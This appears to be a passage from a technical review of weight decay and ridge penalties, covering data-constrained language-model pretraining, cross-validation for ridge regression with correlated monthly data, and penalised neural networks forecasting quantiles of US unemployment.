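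Yilmaz and Heckel found the same double dip in trained networks. A five-layer convolutional network, trained on photographs with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, reached similar test errors at a conventional small $\lambda$ and at a much larger one. ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, behaved similarly. With correct labels and a harder set of photographs, the convolutional network showed a weaker second dip. Combining the penalty with early stopping removed the second dip in the noisy-label test and gave a lower error than either method alone.

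They tested their remedy of separate penalties only in a two-layer ReLU network on simulated data. A larger $\lambda$ on the second layer removed the double dip and lowered the best error. This is surprising because, at the minimum of such a network's penalised loss, the fitted function depends only on the product of the two layers' penalties, so separate penalties can't produce any function that a single $\lambda$ couldn't. The improvement probably came from where training stopped, and it may not recur with a different optimiser or different starting weights. With separate penalties, a forecaster also has to tune more values on the same few validation months.

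### Language models with too little text

Language models provide a much larger test of the penalty. They read a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. If the average loss falls by 0.1, the typical probability of the right token rises by about 10 per cent.

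Developers usually have so much text that they train a language model on most of it only once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, which could be repeated many times. The models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, or 0.75 to 7 per token. The unemployment network's starting ratio of 4.7 falls within that range.

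The first experiments kept the decay coefficient at the customary 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each model. The optimiser was AdamW, with the decay multiplied by the learning rate. More passes kept lowering the training loss, but the loss on held-out text eventually rose. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, and the best held-out loss was 3.75.

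They then tuned the decay as well. The search changed one setting at a time, doubling or halving the decay, until no single change improved the held-out loss. It ended at these values:

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best decay coefficient | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
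| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57, and the largest model's loss is about 3.47 on the fitted curve. Kim and colleagues also extrapolated the curve to an infinitely large model and got 3.43, but they fitted it to only four model sizes.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because the learning rate and the number of passes also change from row to row. In a separate test, the researchers held both fixed for each of two models and varied only the weight decay. The best values were again 1.6 for 300 million parameters and 3.2 for 1.4 billion. These are approximate because the values tested were a factor of two apart.

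The ranking of model sizes thus depended on how the decay was tuned. At a decay of 0.1, a researcher would have concluded that 1.4 billion parameters were too many for this text. Using the smallest model's tuned decay of 0.8 for every size didn't work either, since the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Strongly penalised runs lagged behind for much of training and overtook the others near the end, so a comparison halfway through would have favoured the weaker penalty.

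Further experiments suggest that strong decay worked best because data was scarce. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same web text mixed with nine times as much synthetic text from earlier models. The learning rate and the number of passes over the real text were the same as in the table, but the best decay fell from 1.6 to 0.1.

Averaging the outputs of independently trained models also reduced the need for a penalty, and the best results usually came from half the weight decay and twice the training passes. Averaging cancels part of each model's variance, so each can fit its training data more closely. A forecaster averaging several networks should therefore choose $\lambda$ for the average, since the best value for a single network may be too strong.

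Stronger weight decay didn't help when Llama 3.2, an existing language model with 3 billion parameters, was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text raised its average test score by about 5 percentage points. Stronger decay may not have helped because such a model starts from useful weights and decay pulls them towards zero.

### The cost of a strong penalty

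Kim and colleagues looked for the best combination of settings. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) instead measured the effect of the penalty while keeping the learning rate, batch size and schedule fixed. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes over the data.

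They summarised the results with a formula for the held-out loss:

$$E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of distinct tokens, $R$ the number of passes and $D=UR$ the total number of tokens read. The first three terms describe training on fresh text. The last adds the harm from repetition, which grows with the parameter ratio $N/U$. Fitting the formula separately at each decay level gave:

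| Decay coefficient | Overfitting coefficient $P$ | Loss floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70 per cent, but it also raises the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and fresh text. Ridge has a similar effect in a linear model, where it reduces variance but increases bias.

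A more detailed version of the formula lets the harm grow faster than in proportion to the extra passes. For a model with 250 million parameters, it gives these losses:

| Training text | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens, one pass | 2.82 | 2.97 |
| 100 million tokens, 8 passes | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 100 million tokens, 16 passes | 3.95 | 3.51 |

Strong decay works worse than weaker decay when text is plentiful, but better when the model trains repeatedly on a small sample. It also reduces the harm from overtraining. Going from 8 to 16 passes raises the loss by 0.43 at the weaker setting and by 0.08 at the stronger one.

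New training runs supported this pattern. Lovelace and colleagues trained two models with about 350 million parameters each for six passes over 250 million tokens. Strong decay lowered the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, from 23.4 to 22.9, but the two models scored almost the same on 19 language tasks. With about three times as much computation, the gap in perplexity widened to 2.8 points, although the formula then gave a different model size and number of passes for each penalty.

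Switching to a more heavily filtered text collection changed the overfitting coefficient by only 5 per cent. But when Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to runs that another team had published in 2023, also with a decay of 0.1, they got 0.0029, an eighth of their own value. The two teams used different model designs and training set-ups, which evidently affect overfitting as much as a large change in the penalty does.

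Keeping the learning rate fixed also has a drawback, because Kim and colleagues found that stronger decay allows a higher learning rate. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, therefore searched over both at 110 combinations of model size, text size and number of passes. They fitted a rule for the best decay:

$$\text{best decay}\;\propto\;U^{-0.87}\,N^{0.40}\,R^{0.66}.$$

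Under the fitted rule, doubling the parameters raises the best weight decay by about 32 per cent and doubling the passes raises it by 58 per cent, while doubling the text lowers it by 45 per cent. The best product of decay and learning rate, which sets how much of each weight a step removes, also rose with model size. When fitted to smaller runs, the rule came close to the best settings for a run that needed 16 times as much computation. Reusing the settings of a smaller model gave a clearly worse loss.

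The rule of Baron and colleagues doesn't fully agree with the earlier results. Kim and colleagues found that the best decay stayed near 0.8 when parameters and text grew in proportion, but under the rule, making both ten times larger at the same number of passes reduces the best decay by about two thirds. The optimiser may explain the difference, since Baron and colleagues used Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, instead of AdamW. The ratio of parameters to text is therefore not enough on its own to set the penalty.

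### Comparing different kinds of model

A poorly chosen penalty can also distort a comparison between two kinds of model. Ordinary language models, called autoregressive, predict each token from those before it, while diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random during training. Earlier studies found that diffusion models did better when text was scarce, but those studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds.

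Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. With 257 million parameters, the losses were:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong decay improved both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the final figures don't show that the autoregressive model is better. Xu and colleagues also tuned the decay only for the autoregressive model, then used the same value for the diffusion model. Still, most of the original gap came from too weak a penalty on the autoregressive model. A comparison of forecasting networks that all use a default $\lambda$ could show a gap for the same reason.

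With weight decay already tuned, Xu and colleagues added a second training objective, in which the autoregressive model predicts the next token from partly hidden text. This lowered the loss for every model size and random seed, by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. So even a well-tuned penalty left some overfitting that another method could reduce, particularly in large models.

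### From text to monthly series

The language experiments suggest trying stronger penalties for larger networks on a short economic series, and tuning $\lambda$ separately for each network size. If all sizes share one penalty, comparing them may mainly show which size works best with that penalty.

Linear theory partly supports this. The best $\lambda$ on the summed loss grows in proportion to the number of extra predictors when they add no signal, but it can fall when they do, as in the second theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues. The first case is closer to the unemployment network, because adding hidden units gives it no new data. But the extra units may let it represent a real relationship that a smaller network would miss, so a larger network won't always need a stronger penalty.

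The numerical values from Baron and colleagues' rule don't transfer to the plain forecasting network. For 1,129 parameters, 240 months and 100 passes, the rule gives a decay of about 300. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single step would then multiply every weight by −2. The rule is based on a different kind of model, trained on samples of at least 25 million tokens. Those models also contained normalisation layers, which change how decay works and which the forecasting network lacks.

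Text is also far more predictable than most economic outcomes. The models of Lovelace and colleagues have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would give a perplexity of 32,000, whereas the trained models reached roughly 17 to 25. With so much signal, a penalised model can't beat an unpenalised one merely by shrinking to a naive benchmark, as it can in a monthly series with a weak signal.

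The held-out text came from the same collection as the training text, so it resembles a random sample of months from the same period. These experiments therefore measure overfitting to a limited sample. They don't test whether a penalty helps when the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changes.

Language researchers can measure the effect of a penalty precisely. Kim and colleagues judged each setting on 4 million held-out tokens, and repeated runs of the same model differed by only about 0.008 in loss. Chi and colleagues have only 240 monthly forecasts in their validation sample, so a few unusual months can change which $\lambda$ looks best.

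## Evidence on choosing the penalty strength from past data

The choice of $\lambda$ has to be based on errors in months that the model hasn't seen, which cross-validation estimates from past data. The unpenalised fit has the lowest training error by definition, and raising $\lambda$ can only increase that error, so a forecaster who minimised it would always set $\lambda$ to zero.

### Leave-one-out and generalised cross-validation

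Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one month, fits the model to the others and forecasts the missing month. It does this for every month and averages the squared errors. For ridge regression, a single fit is enough. The fitted values are $\hat y=Hy$, with

$$H=X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top,$$

so raising month $t$'s outcome by 1 raises its own fitted value by $H_{tt}$. Let $f$ be the forecast for month $t$ from a model fitted without it. If we replaced $y_t$ with $f$ and refitted on all the months, the model would fit that point exactly and wouldn't change. Therefore $f=\hat y_t-H_{tt}(y_t-f)$, which rearranges to give the error $y_t-f$ and the average

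$$\mathrm{loo}(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{t}\left(\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{1-H_{tt}}\right)^2 .$$

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each $H_{tt}$ with the average, which is the effective degrees of freedom per observation:

$$\mathrm{gcv}(\lambda)=\frac{\frac1n\sum_t(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\big(1-\mathrm{df}(\lambda)/n\big)^2}.$$

With 240 months and 120 effective degrees of freedom, it multiplies the training error by four.

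In the toy example with three months and four predictors, every $H_{tt}$ is the same, so the two methods agree:

| Penalty strength | Mean squared training error | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Without limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

These outcomes contain no noise, so the near-zero penalty is the right choice. If noise changed them from 1, 2 and 1 to 3, 0 and 1, the cross-validation errors at the first three penalties would be 2.96, 2.88 and 3.08. Cross-validation would then select $\lambda=1$, while training error would still be lowest at zero.

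Neural networks have no such shortcut, because removing a month changes the hidden layers too. Each left-out month requires a new training run.

### A guarantee with more predictors than observations

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that both methods work for ridge regression even when predictors outnumber observations. As the two numbers grow in proportion, the largest gap between either estimate and the true forecast error goes to zero over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values. Ridge with the $\lambda$ that minimises either estimate therefore forecasts as well, in the limit, as ridge with the best possible $\lambda$ in that range. When $\lambda$ is zero and the model fits the data exactly, the numerator and denominator of both formulas are zero, but their ratio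 still has a limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and that limit recovers the forecast error.

The theorem assumes that:

- the outcome is a linear function of the predictors plus noise, and the noise is independent of the predictors and across observations, with constant variance and slightly more than four finite moments;
- observations are independent draws from one distribution, and each observation's predictors are fixed linear combinations of independent components that meet the same moment condition;
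- the variance of the predictors in every direction stays between two positive bounds as predictors are added;
- the sum of the squared true coefficients stays bounded.

In the paper's simulations, which used 6,000 observations and 12,000 predictors, both estimates followed the true error closely. A forecaster with 240 months of data has far fewer observations, and Patil and colleagues warn that convergence could be slow in some problems, for example when the best penalty is near zero.

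Economic panels also violate the third assumption if one factor drives most of the series, because the variance along that factor grows with the number of predictors. The linearity assumption matters less, because *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the GCV result to misspecified linear models. Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, extend both methods from the mean squared error to the whole distribution of errors, which helps with quantile forecasts.

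### When months are correlated

The assumption of independent observations is the hardest to defend for a monthly series. If the noise persists from month to month, a left-out June has nearly the same noise as May and July, which are still in the training data. A model that fits the noise in those months then forecasts June well, so it gets a good cross-validation score even though it overfits.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, worked out the size of the error for normally distributed data. They assume that all the predictors and the noise share one pattern of correlation over time. With $\tau=\mathrm{df}(\lambda)/n$, their corrected estimate is

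$$\text{training error}\;\times\;\frac{S_K}{1-\tau}\;\times\;\frac{\tau}{\tau-\tau_2},$$

where $S_K$ and $\tau_2$ depend on $\lambda$ and on the correlations between months. For independent months, $S_K=1$ and $\tau_2=\tau^2$, and the formula reduces to ordinary GCV.

The next table applies the formula to correlations that decay geometrically with the distance between months. For a new month far from the training sample, it shows the true error as a multiple of the GCV estimate.

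| Effective degrees of freedom per observation | Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 3.26 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 6.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.53 | 8.47 |

GCV underestimates the error by the largest factor where the penalty is weakest, so minimizing GCV tends to give too small a $\lambda$. If the factor were the same at every $\lambda$, the minimum would still fall at the right penalty. An older correction, which adjusts only for correlation in the noise, overstates the error instead, almost fivefold at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.5 degrees of freedom per observation. In the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues, only their own estimate located the best penalty under strong correlation.

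The error in forecasting next month's outcome is smaller than these multiples suggest, because next month also resembles the end of the training sample. If correlation decays geometrically, with correlation $r$ between adjacent months, the paper's approximation for the error $h$ months ahead is $1-r^{2h}$ times the long-run error. With $r=0.9$, that is 19 per cent of the long-run error at one month, 65 per cent at five and 92 per cent at twelve. The same approximation gives about 10 per cent for a left-out month with training months on both sides. Leave-one-out would therefore understate the one-month-ahead error by almost half, and the twelve-month-ahead error by much more.

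The correction requires an estimate of the correlation pattern, which the paper suggests obtaining by fitting a simple form such as geometric decay. It fails if the noise and the predictors have different correlation patterns, because the training error is then no longer proportional to the forecast error. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) offers an alternative that allows non-normal data but, as Atanasov and colleagues note, requires uncorrelated predictors.

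Interest rates and prices persist over time, but the surprises in a well-specified forecast should not, so their patterns are likely to differ in practice. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 2018 result that ordinary cross-validation on several blocks, or folds, remains valid for choosing a model if its residuals are uncorrelated. Adding enough past values of the outcome as predictors can make the residuals uncorrelated for one-month-ahead forecasts, but not for twelve-month-ahead forecasts made every month, because neighbouring forecasts cover eleven of the same months and so share many of the same surprises.

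### Cross-validation for ridge autoregressions

A vector autoregression forecasts several series from their own and each other's past values. *Ridge Regularized Estimation of VAR Models for Inference* (Ballarin, 2024) studies how to choose ridge penalties for such models. The procedure fits the model on an early stretch of data, skips a buffer of $m$ observations, and measures the squared error on a later stretch. Ballarin proves for the simplest case, a single series with a fixed number of lags, that this error converges to the true forecast error for all penalties in a bounded range as both stretches grow. The effect of dependence between the two stretches shrinks exponentially with $m$, so a short buffer can be enough.

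The theorem assumes that the series is stable, which excludes random walks, and that the error terms are independent over time. It also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows, so it doesn't cover models with more parameters than observations.

Ballarin's simulations show that a cross-validated ridge penalty can make estimates less accurate. Ballarin simulated 200 observations 10,000 times and measured how accurately each model estimated the response of each variable to a shock. In a three-variable model, ridge's mean squared error for investment growth was 3 per cent below that of least squares after one period and 40 per cent below after 24. In a seven-variable model with very persistent series, ridge's error for the federal funds rate was 2.2 times that of least squares after one period and 53 times after 24. Ridge pulled the coefficients towards zero, which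 made the series look much less persistent than they were. Ballarin also hadn't standardised the series, so their variances were very different. Cross-validation can find a good strength for a given kind of penalty, but shrinking coefficients towards zero was the wrong kind of penalty for these series.

### Validation in time order

Cross-validation on several folds often trains on months later than the ones it forecasts. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) points out that this can matter when the relationship changes over time. Validation in time order avoids the problem and also works for neural networks:

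1. Set aside the last years of data as the test sample.
2. Starting at the first validation month, fit one model for each candidate $\lambda$, using only data available at that date, and record the loss of its forecast.
3. Move forward a month, refit and forecast again, until the validation sample ends.
4. Choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average validation loss.
5. Keep that $\lambda$, continue refitting through the test sample, and report the test loss once.

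In steps 2 and 3, an expanding window keeps all past months, while a rolling window drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. A rolling window adapts faster to change but leaves less data. With a 120-month window, the largest unemployment network would have 9.4 parameters per observation, twice its starting ratio.

The scale of the penalty also matters with an expanding window. If the training code averages the loss over observations, keeping $\lambda$ fixed as the window grows from 240 to 480 months has the same effect as doubling the penalty on the summed loss. In the simplest linear model, the best penalty on the summed loss stays the same as the window grows. The same scaling issue arises when a forecaster refits on all the data after choosing $\lambda$. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) notes that efficiency results for cross-validation apply to the model fitted without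 the held-out data, not to this final refit.

Forecasting several months ahead requires a gap between the last predictors used for training and the predictors used for the forecast. For a twelve-month-ahead forecast made in December 1989, the latest complete training example pairs the predictors of December 1988 with the outcome of December 1989. The predictors of January 1989 belong with the outcome of January 1990, which nobody knows yet. A program that trains on all rows with predictors dated up to December 1989 would therefore use twelve future outcomes, including the one it is meant to forecast. The same gap must separate the validation sample from the test sample, because the forecaster can only choose $\lambda$ from outcomes known when the test begins.

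Chi and colleagues follow this order, using validation forecasts from 1980 to 1999. Other forecasters have much shorter samples. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes 39 quarterly nowcasts, which are estimates for a quarter before its official figure appears. To choose the penalty for each nowcast, the researchers left out the final quarter and split the earlier data into ten folds. For September 2024, this left 38 quarters, or about four per fold. They set the ridge penalty at 6.9, but lasso had a slightly lower validation error.

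### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster tries four penalty strengths. The losses below are invented, and the last two columns show two ways the test period could turn out.

| Penalty strength | Training loss | Validation loss | Test loss, case A | Test loss, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | **0.96** | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
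| 10 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Naive benchmark | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Choosing the penalty by training loss would give 0.01, which performs worst of the four on later data. Choosing it by validation loss gives 0.1. In case A, this is also the best choice on the test sample, and its error is lower than the naive benchmark's. In case B, its error is 12 per cent higher than the benchmark's, although a penalty of 1 would have given a lower error than the benchmark. The forecaster must still report the relative error of 1.12, because switching to $\lambda=1$ after seeing the test results and reporting 0.97 would turn the test sample into a second validation sample, with no later data left to check the result.

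The validation sample gave little reason to prefer a penalty of 0.1 to a penalty of 1. The weaker penalty's mean squared error was lower by 0.02, which adds up to 4.8 over 240 months. A single crisis month with a squared error of 4.2 under the weaker penalty and 9.0 under the stronger one would account for the whole difference. Even if the monthly differences are independent, a standard deviation of 0.5 would give their average a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 lead.

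A large gap between validation and test loss, as in case B, is a warning sign, but it has several possible causes. The later period may have been harder to forecast, which should also raise the naive benchmark's loss. In case B, the benchmark's loss fell slightly while the model's rose from 0.96 to 1.12, so the remaining explanations are that the validation loss was low by chance or that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changed.

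A chosen $\lambda$ at the edge of the grid is another warning sign. If validation had chosen 10, the largest value in the grid, the best value might have been 100, and the forecaster should extend the grid. If the validation loss keeps falling towards the naive benchmark's as $\lambda$ rises, a longer grid won't help, because the best forecast doesn't use the predictors. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, validation chose the largest penalty in the grid, a billion, in nearly half of the months. A choice at the weak end of the grid suggests trying smaller values, including zero, and checking whether early stopping already provides most of the shrinkage.

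### Many candidates and random seeds

Each extra architecture or penalty gives a useless model another chance to get a good validation score by luck. Suppose that every candidate has a true loss of 1.00, the same as the naive benchmark, and that validation scores vary around it independently with a standard error of 0.03. The best score will on average be about 0.97 with 4 candidates, 0.95 with 10 and 0.92 with 100. Five architectures with twenty penalties each make 100 candidates, so the winner would seem to beat the benchmark by about 8 per cent without any forecasting ability. Real candidates make similar errors in the same months, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A longer validation sample helps slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many months.

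Two training runs with the same $\lambda$ can produce different forecasts because their random seeds set different starting weights. Keeping the run with the best validation score adds another search over the validation data, so averaging the forecasts of several runs is safer. Under squared error, the expected loss of one run equals the loss of the average over all possible runs plus the variance between runs. If that loss is 0.95 and the variance is 0.10, a single run has an expected loss of 1.05, and an average of ten has 0.95 + 0.10/10 = 0.96.

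The stock-return study chose $\lambda$ separately for each of 100 draws of a random-feature model, using a single validation month. The chosen penalties varied enormously, with a median of about 4,600 and a mean of about 470 million in a typical month. Averaging the forecasts smooths out such differences, but all the draws share the same validation month, so an unusual month can distort all the choices at once.

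The best $\lambda$ for an average of several runs can differ from the best one for a single run, as in the language-model experiments. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) derives a version of GCV that estimates the error of an average of ridge regressions. With neural networks, the forecaster can average the runs at each $\lambda$ and then compare the averages' validation losses.

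## A direct test on US unemployment forecasts

Chi and colleagues tested a ridge penalty, with a single $\lambda$ for all layers, on small networks that forecast US unemployment. Their results let readers compare the penalised network with the unpenalised one and the naive benchmark.

### Networks, penalties and training

The candidate networks have zero, one or two hidden layers, with 2, 4 or 8 units per layer. The activation is a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0, 0.5 or 1 for negative inputs. Width and slope don't apply to a model with no hidden layers, so the grid contains 19 architectures.

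The paper gives two ranges for $\lambda$, which multiplies the penalty added to the summed loss. One has 40 values from 0.2 to 10. The other has zero and 51 logarithmically spaced values from 0.001 to 100. Since the published results include unpenalised models, they must come from the second range.

The researchers first train each network for 500 passes through the data from February 1960 to January 1980. Each month after that, they add the latest observation and train for another 100 passes, starting from the previous month's weights. By January 2000, a network has gone through about 24,500 passes, so early stopping is unlikely to give the unpenalised networks much shrinkage.

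The test sample starts in 2000, after the validation sample. It covers about 290 months if the data end in January 2024 and 300 if they end in December 2024. The paper gives both dates.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Chi and colleagues trained separate models for seven quantiles of the change in unemployment, from 5 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent quantile is the change that unemployment stays below with a probability of 0.95, so it measures the risk of a sharp rise. For an outcome $y$, a forecast $q$ and a quantile level $\tau$, the training loss is the pinball loss,

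$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,0).$$

Suppose the forecast of the 95 per cent quantile is a rise of 0.3 percentage points. If unemployment rises by 0.5 points, the loss is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If it rises by 0.1 points, the loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The loss from a forecast that is too low is therefore 19 times the loss from one that is too high by the same amount.

Because of this asymmetry, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast $q$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the outcome. Raising $q$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ adds $(1-\tau)\delta$ to the loss when the outcome is below $q$ and subtracts $\tau\delta$ when it is above. If $F(q)$ is the probability that the outcome is below $q$, the expected change in the loss is $\delta\,(F(q)-\tau)$. The expected loss is therefore lowest where $F(q)=\tau$, which defines the $\tau$-quantile. At the median, the pinball loss is half the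 absolute error.

### The complexity index

The same $\lambda$ shrinks networks of different depths by different amounts, so $\lambda$ is a poor scale for comparing them. Chi and colleagues instead rank models by how much their fitted forecasts vary over the first training window, 1960 to 1980. Their complexity index is

$$r(\psi,\lambda)=\frac{\text{variance of the fitted forecasts with penalty }\lambda}{\text{variance of the fitted forecasts with no penalty}},$$

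where $\psi$ stands for the architecture. An index of 0 means a constant forecast, and an index of 1 means no shrinkage. In a linear model with one predictor, the variance of the forecasts is proportional to the squared coefficient. An index of 0.2 then means that the coefficient keeps $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45 per cent, of its unpenalised size.

(The paper also describes the denominator as the variance of the naive forecasts. That can't be right, because a constant forecast has zero variance.)

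For each index value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the researchers picked the combination of architecture and $\lambda$ whose index was closest. They then chose among these eleven models by validation loss. A search over all combinations gave very similar results, according to the paper.

### Results with and without a penalty

The naive benchmark is the unconditional quantile, re-estimated every month. The next table gives its loss in the test sample, followed by the network's loss minus the naive loss at three levels of complexity. Negative numbers mean the network did better. The standard errors in parentheses allow for correlation between months.

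| Quantile | Naive loss | Index 0.2 | Index 0.5 | Index 1 (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.7 | −4.5 (1.3) | +14.4 (9.6) | +66.5 (16.8) |
| 10% | 63.7 | +1.7 (3.7) | +10.4 (4.8) | +24.1 (6.7) |
| 25% | 54.4 | +0.3 (2.8) | +8.3 (4.2) | +23.3 (4.8) |
| 50% | 54.0 | −3.2 (2.5) | +1.6 (3.9) | +27.2 (4.9) |
| 75% | 61.6 | −6.5 (5.4) | −5.4 (6.5) | +2.5 (5.8) |
| 90% | 79.6 | −9.1 (6.2) | −17.6 (11.0) | +5.0 (8.3) |
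| 95% | 95.6 | −27.5 (12.3) | −19.6 (11.2) | +28.6 (19.2) |

Chi and colleagues divide every loss by $\tau(1-\tau)$, which is 0.25 at the median but only 0.0475 at the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. This enlarges the losses in the tails, so losses are easier to compare across quantiles as percentages of the naive loss. At index 0.2, the network's loss is 29 per cent below the naive loss at the 95 per cent quantile and 6 per cent below it at the median. Without a penalty, it is 30 per cent above at the 95 per cent quantile and 50 per cent above at the median.

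The unpenalised network did worse than a benchmark forecast without predictors at each of the seven quantiles, in both the validation and the test sample. In the test sample, the evidence is strong for the four lowest quantiles, where the differences are 3.6 to 5.5 standard errors. At the 75 and 90 per cent quantiles, the differences are less than one standard error, so the unpenalised network may be no worse than the benchmark there.

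The damage may depend on the size of the networks. Carriero and colleagues used an unpenalised linear model to forecast four US series, including unemployment, training it on 399 months and testing it on the next 399. For each series, the squared forecast error rose sharply as the number of coefficients approached 399 and fell again beyond it. The hidden-layer networks of Chi and colleagues have between 265 and 1,129 parameters, against 480 to 768 months of data in the test period. Many are therefore fairly close to the size at which double descent raises the error most, if the parameter count is a fair guide. A much larger unpenalised network might forecast less badly.

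### Gains in the upper tail

The index of 0.2 in the table is convenient for comparison, but validation didn't choose it for any of the seven quantiles. A forecaster in 2000 would have picked the model with the lowest validation loss and obtained these results:

| Quantile | Index chosen | Validation difference | Test difference | Test difference, % of naive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.1 (0.1) | −0.1 |
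| 10% | 0.1 | −4.8 | −0.2 (2.9) | −0.4 |
| 25% | 0.1 | −3.6 | −1.0 (1.8) | −1.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | −3.4 | −2.5 (2.1) | −4.7 |
| 75% | 0.3 | −10.7 | −7.3 (5.6) | −11.8 |
| 90% | 0.3 | −17.4 | −19.9 (10.7) | −25.1 |
| 95% | 0.1 | −21.4 | −16.6 (7.8) | −17.4 |

The chosen network did at least slightly better than the benchmark at every quantile. The average improvement was about 9 per cent in the test sample and 10 per cent in the validation sample, so choosing the model on the validation data exaggerated its accuracy only slightly.

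At the 95 per cent quantile, the validation loss was 0.3 lower with an index of 0.1 than with 0.2, a difference far smaller than the standard errors of the losses. Selecting 0.1 on this basis reduced the test gain from 27.5 to 16.6. The lower gain is the fairer estimate of what the method would have achieved, since 0.2 did better only on the test data.

Nearly all of the improvement is in the upper quantiles, where the network forecasts the risk of rising unemployment. In the charts, the upper quantiles vary a lot over time while the lower ones stay fairly flat. Unemployment can jump in a recession but usually falls slowly, so the predictors are more informative about large increases than large decreases. The network beats the benchmark at every index from 0.1 to 0.6 at the 95 per cent quantile, but only up to 0.3 at the median.

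Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, found a similar pattern for US economic growth, where the bad outcomes are in the lower tail. They used the linear version of the method, a ridge-penalised quantile regression on 123 series, to forecast average growth over the next four quarters. They used validation to choose the penalties, which were $\lambda=0.56$ for the quantiles from 5 to 25 per cent and $\lambda=100$ for all the higher ones, where the series hardly affected the forecast. However, they chose the strongest penalty whose loss was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. With the penalties that minimised the validation loss, the series influenced every part of the distribution.

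The same study shows a drawback of using one $\lambda$ for every predictor. Ortiz and Rodrigo added an index of disagreement among US central bankers, derived from the minutes of their meetings. With no penalty on the index's coefficient, the total loss fell by 4.1 per cent. When they penalised it as heavily as the other series, the loss fell by only 0.03 per cent, because the penalty shrank the coefficient to a median of 7 per cent of its size in the lower quantiles and 0.07 per cent in the middle ones. Similarly, the common $\lambda$ in the unemployment network could suppress a single strong predictor along with the noise.

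### Linear and nonlinear networks

Chi and colleagues repeated the exercise with the activation slope fixed at 1, which makes every model linear. The test differences from the naive loss were:

| Quantile | Network, index 0.2 | Linear, index 0.2 | Network, no penalty | Linear, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.5 | −4.4 | +66.5 | +59.1 |
| 10% | +1.7 | +0.2 | +24.1 | +38.9 |
| 25% | +0.3 | −1.0 | +23.3 | +15.3 |
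| 50% | −3.2 | −3.8 | +27.2 | +7.1 |
| 75% | −6.5 | −5.7 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| 90% | −9.1 | −14.7 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| 95% | −27.5 | −27.0 | +28.6 | +27.1 |

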